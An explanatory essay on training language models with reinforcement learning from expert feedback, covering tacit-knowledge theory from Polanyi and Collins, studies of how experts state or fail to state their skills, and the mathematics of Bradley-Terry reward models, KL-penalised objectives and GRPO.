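# Reinforcement learning from expert feedback and the transfer of tacit professional knowledge

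## Tacit knowledge and training by feedback

Reinforcement learning from expert feedback trains a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) on the judgements of professionals such as doctors, lawyers, investors or engineers. The professionals compare, grade or correct the model's outputs, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what they approved. The method is of most interest where the professionals' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it in their work but cannot fully put it into words.

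Sorting the day's financial news is a small example. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), written by a team from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes how the firm's investors decide which articles a senior colleague should read. One Financial Times headline reports that Trump insists Greenland is his, and another that US stocks fell sharply after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both mix geopolitics with finance, but an investor can tell at a glance to drop the first and keep the second. Yet investors "get stuck when articulating their decision process". Similarly, a senior lawyer who strikes a paragraph from a junior's draft often sees that it is wrong well before she can say what rule it breaks, if she ever can.

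Tacit knowledge is a nuisance between colleagues and a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a machine to do the work. On six sorting tasks that depend on such knowledge, leading commercial models matched the labels of Bridgewater's investors only about half the time when the instructions simply named the task. The experts then wrote fuller instructions and suggested a third label, "relevant but uninteresting", for items such as a small company's flotation. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s but then stopped improving. When the Bridgewater team trained an open model on labelled examples, it reached 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best instructed model. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, "accuracy" means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, and the publisher sells the training service that the team used.

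### Polanyi's thesis

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". That claim is very broad, and an article from the same year explains it more fully.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) attributes the gap between what people know and what they can say to how they direct their attention. Someone who picks out a familiar face in a crowd relies on the eyes, the nose and the set of the mouth, but attends *from* these to the face. Polanyi calls awareness of the parts subsidiary and awareness of the whole focal. People can rely on parts they cannot identify, so they can be sure of the face but have little to say about how they recognized it.

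Professional training involves a lot of tacit knowledge. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teacher can show them cases and name the disease, but according to Polanyi neither words nor pictures convey what the students finally learn. Each student has to discover the pattern himself, and afterwards he cannot put it into words either. Polanyi found support in an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right moments, yet could not identify the syllables that set it off. So people can pass on knowledge through cases and verdicts (judgements without reasons) without ever stating it. People who train models on expert verdicts hope that machines can learn in a similar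 way.

A written rule might not help much anyway. For example, nobody learns to ride a bicycle by memorizing Polanyi's rule for staying upright, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of imbalance.

Not everyone accepts the account in terms of attention. In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2020) points out that tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge, and that these conditions are hard to satisfy together. If nobody can say anything about its content, it is hard to see what the person knows, but once somebody spells the content out, it is no longer tacit. Thornton answers that experts can convey what they know, though only by practical demonstration in a particular situation, and only to people able to recognise what is being shown. A man who recognises his own raincoat may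 be looking closely at the sleeve and the shoulder, and he can point to them even though he lacks a tailor's vocabulary. An expert can likewise point to the sentence that spoils a draft without having a general rule to offer.

Chick-sexing, a favourite example in this literature, suggests some caution about the claim that experts "cannot say" how they do their work, since some cannot give the rule because they stopped needing it years ago. Experienced chick-sexers sort 1,000 to 1,400 day-old chicks an hour by sex with 98% accuracy, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1986 as if even the sorters could not explain how. But Thornton notes that many of them learned with the help of diagrams, which they outgrew once the skill became second nature.

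### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides what Polanyi had lumped together into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain to others but do not. Collins encountered it in the 1970s among scientists learning to build a new type of laser, who needed contact with someone who already knew how. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives ordinary reasons why people leave such things unsaid. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to hear. With some effort, anyone can make this knowledge explicit, at least a little at a time.

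Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, though Collins thinks that scientists can in principle.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because the group decides what counts as right. Collins sees no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit by incremental steps from present knowledge, though he does not rule out that some genius will find one.

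Judgements on text can draw on relational and collective tacit knowledge, but much less on somatic knowledge. A lawyer may reject a clause because this client once lost a dispute over the same wording, which nobody told the drafter. She may reject a letter because one does not address a judge in that tone. A surgeon who reads a report of an operation may notice, from her experience of performing it, that a step would be awkward to carry out as described. Her feedback is then a judgement about a bodily skill, and no number of such judgements will teach anyone to hold a scalpel.

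Collins adds that the kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so an expert's "I can't say why" is not enough to tell which kind is involved. In the Bridgewater case, the label "relevant but uninteresting" looks relational, since the experts could supply it once they worked on the problem. The knowledge that even the best instructions left out may have been collective, or it may have been more relational knowledge that nobody had yet put into words. Collins would not credit a machine with knowledge in either case, because machines do not share human social life, but a developer can set that aside and ask only whether the model's judgements resemble the expert's.

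### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, worked through long lists of if-then rules, such as "if the patient has these signs and the culture grows this, suspect that organism." MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on blood infections, had several hundred. Knowledge engineers got these rules largely by interviewing specialists, which was slow. A specialist would offer a rule, see at once that the program's answer to a new case was wrong, and add an exception, and then the next case would need another. The field called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026) cites 1987 work by the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who attributed the bottleneck to experts' difficulty verbalising the cues, distinctions and reasoning that guide their decisions.

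The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had given a reason to expect this in 1945. He argued that not every skill can consist in grasping a proposition. People grasp propositions well or badly, so grasping one is itself a skill, which would require grasping a second proposition, and so on forever. Using rules must therefore depend at some point on a skill that is not a further rule. A computer applies its rules mechanically, but deciding whether a rule's terms apply still takes skill. For example, a rule for patients who "look ill" is of no use until somebody judges who looks ill.

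Part of the bottleneck may lie in the interview, though. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models used records of what experts did to write out the knowledge behind it. These write-ups improved people's decisions more than the experts' own explanations did, and also did more to narrow the gap in scores between novices and experts. A language model can therefore articulate some of what an expert cannot. The result doesn't show how much, because experts' own explanations are not a hard standard to beat if Hoffman was right about experts.

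### Training a model on feedback

An expert can train a model through feedback without having to state the rules she follows. She judges cases, which she is good at, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its outputs suit her better.

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers set these numbers by making the model predict the next word over an enormous amount of text, which gives it fluency and much factual information. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller round of training for a particular purpose. In its simplest form, developers supply finished answers for the model to imitate, so someone must be able to write those answers.

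In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The reward contains no explanation and can be just a 1 or 0. The expert does not need to be able to write the ideal answer, as long as she can recognise a better one.

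With an expert as the source of the reward, the loop has four steps:

1. The model answers a task from the expert's field, usually several times over. It might produce four summaries of the same patient record.
2. The expert judges the answers.
3. Developers turn the judgements into a reward. They can check new answers against the expert's label, or, since no expert can look at every answer that training generates, they can fit a second model that predicts which outputs experts would prefer. This is the reward model, and it has a mathematics of its own.
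4. Training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable, and the loop starts again, sometimes with fresh judgements from the expert and sometimes with the reward model alone.

Two papers established this loop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots and choose the better one. About 900 choices were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to specify. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the loop to language. Contractors ranked a model's answers, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the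 resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. However, the contractors were not specialists, and the aim was general helpfulness rather than the judgement of any profession.

Developers now pay for specialists' time, in a market that has grown up around such work, and often they skip the reward model and score answers against an expert's label or written criteria. The 2022 paper used a method that trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. The Bridgewater team reports in its Thinking Machines post that it began with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no such network. GRPO samples several answers to one task and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers about the same article score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more probable and the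 last two less. GRPO raised the team's open model from 44.8% to 73.5%, roughly the level the commercial models had reached with written instructions. How well an expert's labels transfer also depends a good deal on the engineering. The remaining eleven points came from changes to the training method, such as alternating batches from the different tasks and penalising the model for drifting from the best version of itself so far.

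### Four forms of feedback

Experts can give their judgement in four main forms. In a comparison, the expert chooses the better of two outputs for the same task. A grade is a score or label for a single output, such as four out of five or "not relevant". A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to score outputs. A critique is a written comment on what is right or wrong in an output, and why.

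These forms of feedback differ in how much the expert must put into words. Comparisons and grades require no explanation. To write a rubric, she must state general rules in advance, as the knowledge engineers asked experts to do, which risks the same trouble. To write a critique, she comments on a single output in front of her, so she can point, as Thornton describes. If she rewrites the passage instead, her correction also provides a comparison, since she evidently prefers the new version.

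The abbreviation RLEF can stand for reinforcement learning from expert feedback or reinforcement learning from *execution* feedback, a different method for training models to write code. In the second method, the computer runs the model's program and the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests, so no expert has to judge the output.

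## What experts can do but not state

Training on verdicts makes the most sense if an expert's verdicts reflect knowledge that she leaves out of her explanations. If she could write everything down, developers could put it into the model's instructions and skip the training. Psychologists tested versions of this premise long before language models existed, and found that experts leave out a great deal when they explain their work, but that they can state much of it when asked in the right way.

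### What surgeons leave out

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that surgical training depends heavily on expert surgeons describing procedures completely and accurately. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of 46 steps. On average the experts omitted 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They also tended to say what to do but not how, and explained how to perform fewer than four of the 27 actions.

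The researchers attribute this to automation. With years of practice, the steps of a skill merge and the surgeon no longer has to think about them, so she unintentionally leaves them out when she explains the skill.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering such steps. The interviewer takes the expert through the task piece by piece and asks about decisions as well as visible actions. In this study, the questioning raised the average number of steps described from 20 to 31 out of 46.

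The full list came from the same kind of interviews, with three more surgeons. So somebody could state the steps that one surgeon omitted, and in Collins's terms those steps look relational. The study therefore shows that a single expert's account is badly incomplete, at least for one operation and three teachers. But a step that no surgeon could put into words would never have made the list, so the study can't show how many such steps there are.

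### A written rule for sexing chicks

Chick-sexing looks like a harder case because, according to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), expert sorters claim that they often have no idea how they tell a chick's sex by looking at its rear end.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the part that mattered in 18 pictures of the relevant region. In each he circled a small bead, about the size of a pinhead in a live chick. The two psychologists compared the beads and noticed that the males' bulged outwards while the females' were flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes. They then wrote a single sheet of illustrated instructions, in which they explained where to find the bead and compared the male's to a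 ball or a watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree.

Students and academics who knew nothing about chicks sorted 60.5% of the pictures correctly before reading the instruction sheet and 84% after reading it for about a minute. A comparison group that took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job sorted 72% of the same pictures correctly.

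A minute of reading still can't replace 24 years of practice. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen such pictures before. They were used to live birds, where they can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a live chick, which takes considerable dexterity.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the sheet captured what the professionals were doing. Before the instruction, the pictures novices got wrong had little to do with those professionals got wrong (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Afterwards, novices who followed the rule tended to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation rose to 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professional group.

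The professionals had learned by sorting live birds and getting an expert's verdicts on the results. Unlike the sorters Thornton describes, none remembered being shown a simple diagram. They estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. They did learn the skill this way, but slowly, even though the most useful part of it fits on one page.

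Much of the extra time went on extremely rare types, in which the shape of the bead is hard to make out. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sorters recognise these by matching them to examples they have seen, and suggest that an album of them would speed up learning. On this account, sorters use a rule for the common cases and need examples only where the rule doesn't fit, which is a smaller role for examples than the folklore about chick-sexers gives them.

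Carlson himself never had to formulate the rule. He pointed, which Thornton says experts can do, and somebody else found the words.

### A formula in place of the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied expert judgment without interviewing the experts. He used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged 861 psychiatric patients, seeing only each patient's profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists rated each one from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing that person's ratings. The calculation didn't use the diagnoses, so each formula could only capture what was in the psychologist's ratings.

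Goldberg then compared both the formulas and the psychologists with the diagnoses. In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients, about 86 each, and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. However, the margins were small and neither method was very accurate. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas.

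It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original. Goldberg explains it by consistency. A clinician gets bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. An equation from the "lens model", a standard framework for studying judgement, separates the parts of a judge's accuracy:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

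Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. *R*ₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the truth, and *R*ₛ measures how well another weighted sum can predict the judge's ratings. *G* is the agreement between those two sums. *C* is the agreement between the parts of the truth and the ratings that the sums fail to predict, so it captures any skill the judge has that a weighted sum misses.

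The formula fitted to the judge has an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ, which in Goldberg's data is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The typical psychologist was only partly predictable (*R*ₛ was 0.77), which lowers the 0.31 to 0.24. The term involving *C* adds about 0.05, for a total just under 0.29, which matches the reported 0.28 apart from rounding. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore raises accuracy by 0.07 by removing inconsistency, but loses the 0.05 that came from skill.

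If the psychologists saw something in the profiles that adding up scores couldn't capture, it would show in that 0.05. They believed they did see more. According to the lore of the test, psychotic and neurotic profiles differ in complicated patterns among the scores, but on this task simple addition captured most of what the psychologists knew. So experts can be mistaken about how they judge, as well as unable to explain it. The formula doesn't show how they judge, though, because it could predict their ratings well without resembling their thinking.

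Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average didn't improve the result, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses did better, at 0.44, so it makes sense to learn from true outcomes where they are known.

How far this generalises depends on the task. In their 2008 meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled roughly five decades of studies that used the same equation, covering about 250 judgement tasks. Average accuracy was fairly high, which suggests that Goldberg's psychologists were weak judges or had a hard task. Karelaia and Hogarth also examined when replacing judges with their formulas improves accuracy. The equation implies that it won't always, because a judge beats her own formula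 when the skill that a weighted sum misses adds more to her accuracy than her inconsistency takes away.

Goldberg showed that experts' verdicts alone can contain enough of their knowledge to be worth learning from. He didn't have the psychologists write down their rules so that he could test those too, so it is unclear whether their explanations would have worked as well. Two 2026 studies use language models to compare what experts say with what they do. Neither used reinforcement learning, but both are relevant to whether expert behaviour contains anything for it to learn.

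### Extracting the knowledge of maths tutors

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota used a collection of maths-tutoring conversations with children in first to fifth grade. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had later written the replies they would have given instead.

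Wang and colleagues, who built the collection, had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis. They condensed the answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, and the strategies include explaining a concept, asking a question, giving a hint and encouraging the student. These lists served as the knowledge that experts could state.

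To produce the rival guidance, Cho's team gave 320 conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to infer the experts' thinking from the two sets of replies. GPT-4o wrote eight steps of plain advice for the tutor, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, clarifying the concept, asking probing questions, and ending with encouragement. The team also had GPT-4o write two other versions, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' own guidance.

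GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. Separately, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one set, or none, before replying to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human. The table gives the average results, with the novices' replies measured against those of the expert teachers.

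| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Stated by experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, free form | 0.72 | −0.09 (slightly above) |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the free-form guidance than with the experts' menu, and the gap between novices and experts was 0.517 points smaller. Both differences are statistically significant, though neither is large on a 10-point scale. The experts' menu, which was based on interviews with four expert tutors, also did no better than guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations.

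The free-form guidance improved on the experts' menu mostly in tone. Among the novices, it shrank the caring gap by 0.818 points more than the menu did, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. GPT-4o's own replies followed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues found that about 60% of the replies novices wrote with the free-form guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with guidance GPT-4o had produced without conversations. The free-form guidance puts acknowledging the child's effort near the top, while the experts' menu lists encouragement as one of about ten options.

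Any teacher could say "praise the effort before you correct the mistake", so it is an odd example of knowledge that experts can't express. The four tutors may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the interviewers may have dropped it when they turned the answers into menus. The format of the guidance also seems to matter. When GPT-4o had to fit the lessons from the same conversations into three steps, novices did no better with them than with the experts' menu. Cho and colleagues conclude that a model needs freedom in how it writes to capture the nuances of tacit knowledge. A simpler explanation is that beginners find eight concrete instructions easier to follow than three abstract ones.

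The team also tested whether the guidance needed to be about maths. They gave GPT-4o general advice on handling wrong answers, taken from two American universities' and colleges' teaching pages, and its replies scored about as well overall as with the free-form guidance. The generic advice did at least as well on caring but scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness, so the conversations contained something specific to teaching maths. But since the experts' menu was not significantly worse on usefulness, experts may have largely managed to state this part.

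The scoring is the study's weakest point. A language model scored replies that the same model had written or that followed its guidance. It scored GPT-4o without guidance about 0.04 points below the expert teachers, and GPT-4o with the free-form guidance 0.675 points above them. Either GPT-4o was already an expert tutor, or the scores don't capture some of what makes expert tutors good. No children took part in the experiments, so nobody knows which replies would have taught them more.

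The team checked GPT-4o's scores against the ratings of eight university students with an average of nearly three years' experience tutoring maths, who rated 40 replies between them. Their average ratings ranked the replies much as GPT-4o did, with an overall rank correlation of 0.71. Agreement was strongest on caring, at 0.79, and only moderate on usefulness, at 0.54. So GPT-4o's scores are more trustworthy on tone, where the gain appeared, than on whether a reply helps a child learn. The main results also held when the team replaced GPT-4o with other models, including a Grok model as the scorer and two recent Claude models for the whole procedure.

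Two other findings suggest that the model was learning from the experts' behaviour, at least to some extent. Guidance drawn from one to three conversations gave low and unstable scores, which rose and then levelled off as more conversations were used. Guidance extracted by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did no better than no guidance and worse than the experts' own. Extracting knowledge from expert behaviour therefore seems to take a fairly capable model.

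### When stated criteria made a model worse

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model imitate individual experts. Nine experts, three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. They judged six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then answered a questionnaire about their professional background, their scoring criteria and their reasoning on some example proposals.

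The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Without any information about the expert, the model averaged 16% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on a small number of each expert's scores raised this to 33%, so it did learn something from the scores alone.

To test the value of explanations, the team used model editing, which inserts new information by changing some of a model's internal numbers while disturbing the rest as little as possible. An edit that described only the expert's background gave an average accuracy of 29%. When the team added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two points for one. When the team also added the experts' reasoning on the examples, accuracy was below the background-only result for seven of the nine.

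The evidence is too thin to conclude that experts' explanations are worse than useless. Six of the seven falls were under five points, and the other was 13. If the criteria made no difference, eight changes would still split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one small model and one editing method. The method may have been at fault rather than the criteria, because model editing was developed mainly to correct facts, such as who holds an office, and a description of how someone judges a business plan is very different. Bridgewater's investors had more success with written instructions, which considerably raised the accuracy of commercial models.

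Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts rely on tacit knowledge that doesn't fit into explicit rules, but they also offer two rival explanations. The experts filled in the questionnaire after they had done the scoring, so their criteria may be rationalisations of decisions made on other grounds. The experts' standards may also have changed. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The criteria might therefore describe an expert's later standards accurately but fail to predict her earlier scores.

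If the experts' stated criteria are rationalisations, developers should trust the verdicts over the explanations. But if the experts' standards drift, the verdicts change too, and a model can't match scores that the expert wouldn't repeat. Goldberg's psychologists were also inconsistent, but he could check their formulas against the patients' diagnoses, whereas there is no comparable record for checking judgements of how innovative a business proposal is.

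Across the edited models, accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness and 6% for whether the proposal met a real need. Lin and colleagues think that the harder qualities depend on value judgements and on knowledge from outside the proposal. Verdicts can also leave out such knowledge. If an expert marks a product down because she has seen three like it fail, her score doesn't include that reason. A model without information about those failures may need her explanation more than her score.

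### How much of the premise survives

There is good evidence that experts' explanations are incomplete, sometimes badly so, and that a model can learn useful things from their verdicts without any explanation. These studies give little support to the stronger claim that the missing knowledge cannot be stated. Other surgeons supplied the missing steps, a page of instructions covered most of chick-sexing, and most of what the maths tutors left out was a friendly opening.

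The strong claim could still be true in other work. In a fair test, the same experts would write their criteria, with a skilled interviewer's help, before scoring anything. Developers would then give one copy of a model the criteria and train another on the scores, and experts who didn't know which was which would judge the results. Neither of the 2026 studies did this.

It matters to developers whether experts cannot state what they know or just have not done so, because verdicts are an inefficient way to teach something that fits on a page. It is more efficient to first ask experts to point out what matters in particular cases, and have an interviewer or a language model look for the rule. Verdicts are then most useful for the cases that the rule gets wrong.

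## How expert comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a number for every output, but an expert who compares two outputs only says which is better. Developers settle for these choices because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a model's answers. The mathematics for turning choices into numbers is much older than language models.

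### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), looked for a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. Someone who compares the same two specimens on different days may choose differently, because the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. These fluctuations often reverse the order when the specimens are close in quality and rarely do when they are far apart, so the share of comparisons that one specimen wins shows how far apart they are. In Thurstone's simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, the distance is √2 times *x*, where *x* is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of wins below it.

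Developers of language models mostly use a close relative, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each output has a reward *r*, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This probability is the logistic function of the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B). A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives close to 100%. Equivalently, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

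Suppose ten radiologists compare two reports on the same scan, and eight prefer report A to report B. The odds are 4 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two reports' scores is the natural log of the odds, so the gap here is ln 4, or 1.39. Six of the ten prefer B to a third report, C, which makes a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The gaps add up to ln 6, or 1.79, so the model predicts that radiologists would prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even though nobody compared A with C or gave a reason for any choice. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, also gives 86%.

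That prediction is rough because each pair received only ten votes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 98%. The addition also assumes that all three reports lie on a single scale. Radiologists might prefer A to B because it is more complete, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it puts the urgent finding first. No set of three numbers can represent all three preferences. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his method's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that it allows formal checks of consistency. Here, the radiologists could compare A with C to check whether about 86% choose A.

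### How reliable holistic comparisons are

Education researchers use the same technique and call it comparative judgement. Assessors choose the better of two pieces of work, and software fits the Bradley-Terry model to their choices to give every piece a score. Nobody has to write a marking scheme, which makes the method attractive for qualities that are hard to specify, such as a pupil's understanding of a concept.

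Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of such comparisons from a range of disciplines. One test of reliability splits the assessors at random into two groups, fits a separate scale to each group's choices and correlates the two. A second measure, which needs no splitting, estimates how much of the variation in the scores is more than measurement error:

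reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Kinnear and colleagues found that the second measure is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between assessors if researchers require at least 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. They also concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 essays, that means at most 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950. The earlier guidelines they collected recommended between 10 and 41 comparisons per item, depending partly on the reliability wanted.

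So people can produce a stable ranking from untrained intuition about what is "better", even when they cannot state their criteria. However, *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* cites research showing that the second measure can overstate reliability when assessors hold different standards, or when software chooses each new pair based on earlier results. Thurstone had already warned that a common scale is safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way", and combining the judgments of divided experts is a separate problem. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* points out that studies of second-language writing have mostly used fairly short texts, and questions whether the method works as well when texts are long and similar in quality, as professional documents often are.

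Agreement also doesn't show that the assessors are responding to the right thing. If they all favour neat handwriting, they will agree on which essays are best, however good or bad the writing is. Buckley and Kimbell write in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that much of the research in their field has strong evidence of reliability but mostly doesn't spell out how assessors reach their judgements.

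### Fitting the reward model

Comparative judgement gives scores only to the essays that assessors have seen, whereas a reward model has to score new text.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. Developers start from a language model that has already learned to write answers of the right kind, and add a final layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. They then adjust the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

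loss = −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))

Here σ is the logistic function, so the loss is small when the model gave the expert's actual choice a high probability. For the ten verdicts on A and B, a reward model that scores both reports equally has an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 1.39 in A's favor lowers the loss to its minimum of 0.50. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.65, because the model then gives far too low a probability to the choice of the two radiologists who preferred B.

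Experts often give only one verdict per pair, so the reward model has to learn from similarities between pairs. If radiologists keep choosing reports that give the size of a nodule, the model learns to score such reports higher, including new ones, even though nobody wrote a rule about nodules. If expert comparisons transfer tacit knowledge at all, they do so when the model generalizes in this way.

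The loss depends only on differences in reward between reports on the same scan. Adding 5 to the reward of every report on one scan changes none of the predicted choices, so a chest report with a reward of 2 isn't necessarily better than a knee report with a reward of 1. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift doesn't change the best policy either.

### Reward minus drift

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest reward it can. But the reward model has learned from the kind of text the starting model writes, and it may be badly wrong about anything else. A policy that cares only about reward may also end up giving one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

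objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the average, over the outputs the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

Suppose the model can write only reports A and B, starts out writing each half the time, and gets a reward of 1.39 for A and 0 for B. Writing A every time would raise the average reward from 0.69 to 1.39, but with β = 1 the penalty would be 0.69, which cancels the gain. Writing A 80% of the time gives an average reward of 1.11 and a penalty of only 0.19. The reward minus the penalty is then 0.92, the highest value possible.

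The best policy always has the same form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, β = 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1.39), or 4, which gives A a probability of 80%. Halving β to 0.5 raises the multiplier to 16, which gives A 94%.

With β = 1 and an even start, the policy reproduces the split among the radiologists, so one time in five it writes the report that most of them rejected. That may be acceptable when the reports differ only in matters of taste, but hardly when the rejected one misses a fracture. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the model had begun by writing A only 1% of the time, β = 0.5 would raise that to just 14%. Feedback works best on things a model already does fairly often, which is one reason developers usually train it on finished examples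 first.

### Training the policy with PPO or GRPO

Nobody can compute the best policy directly, because *Z* is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers approximate it by sampling outputs, scoring them and adjusting the model's probabilities accordingly. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward.

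*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which saves that cost by comparing each output with the rest of its group. The comparison gives each output an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

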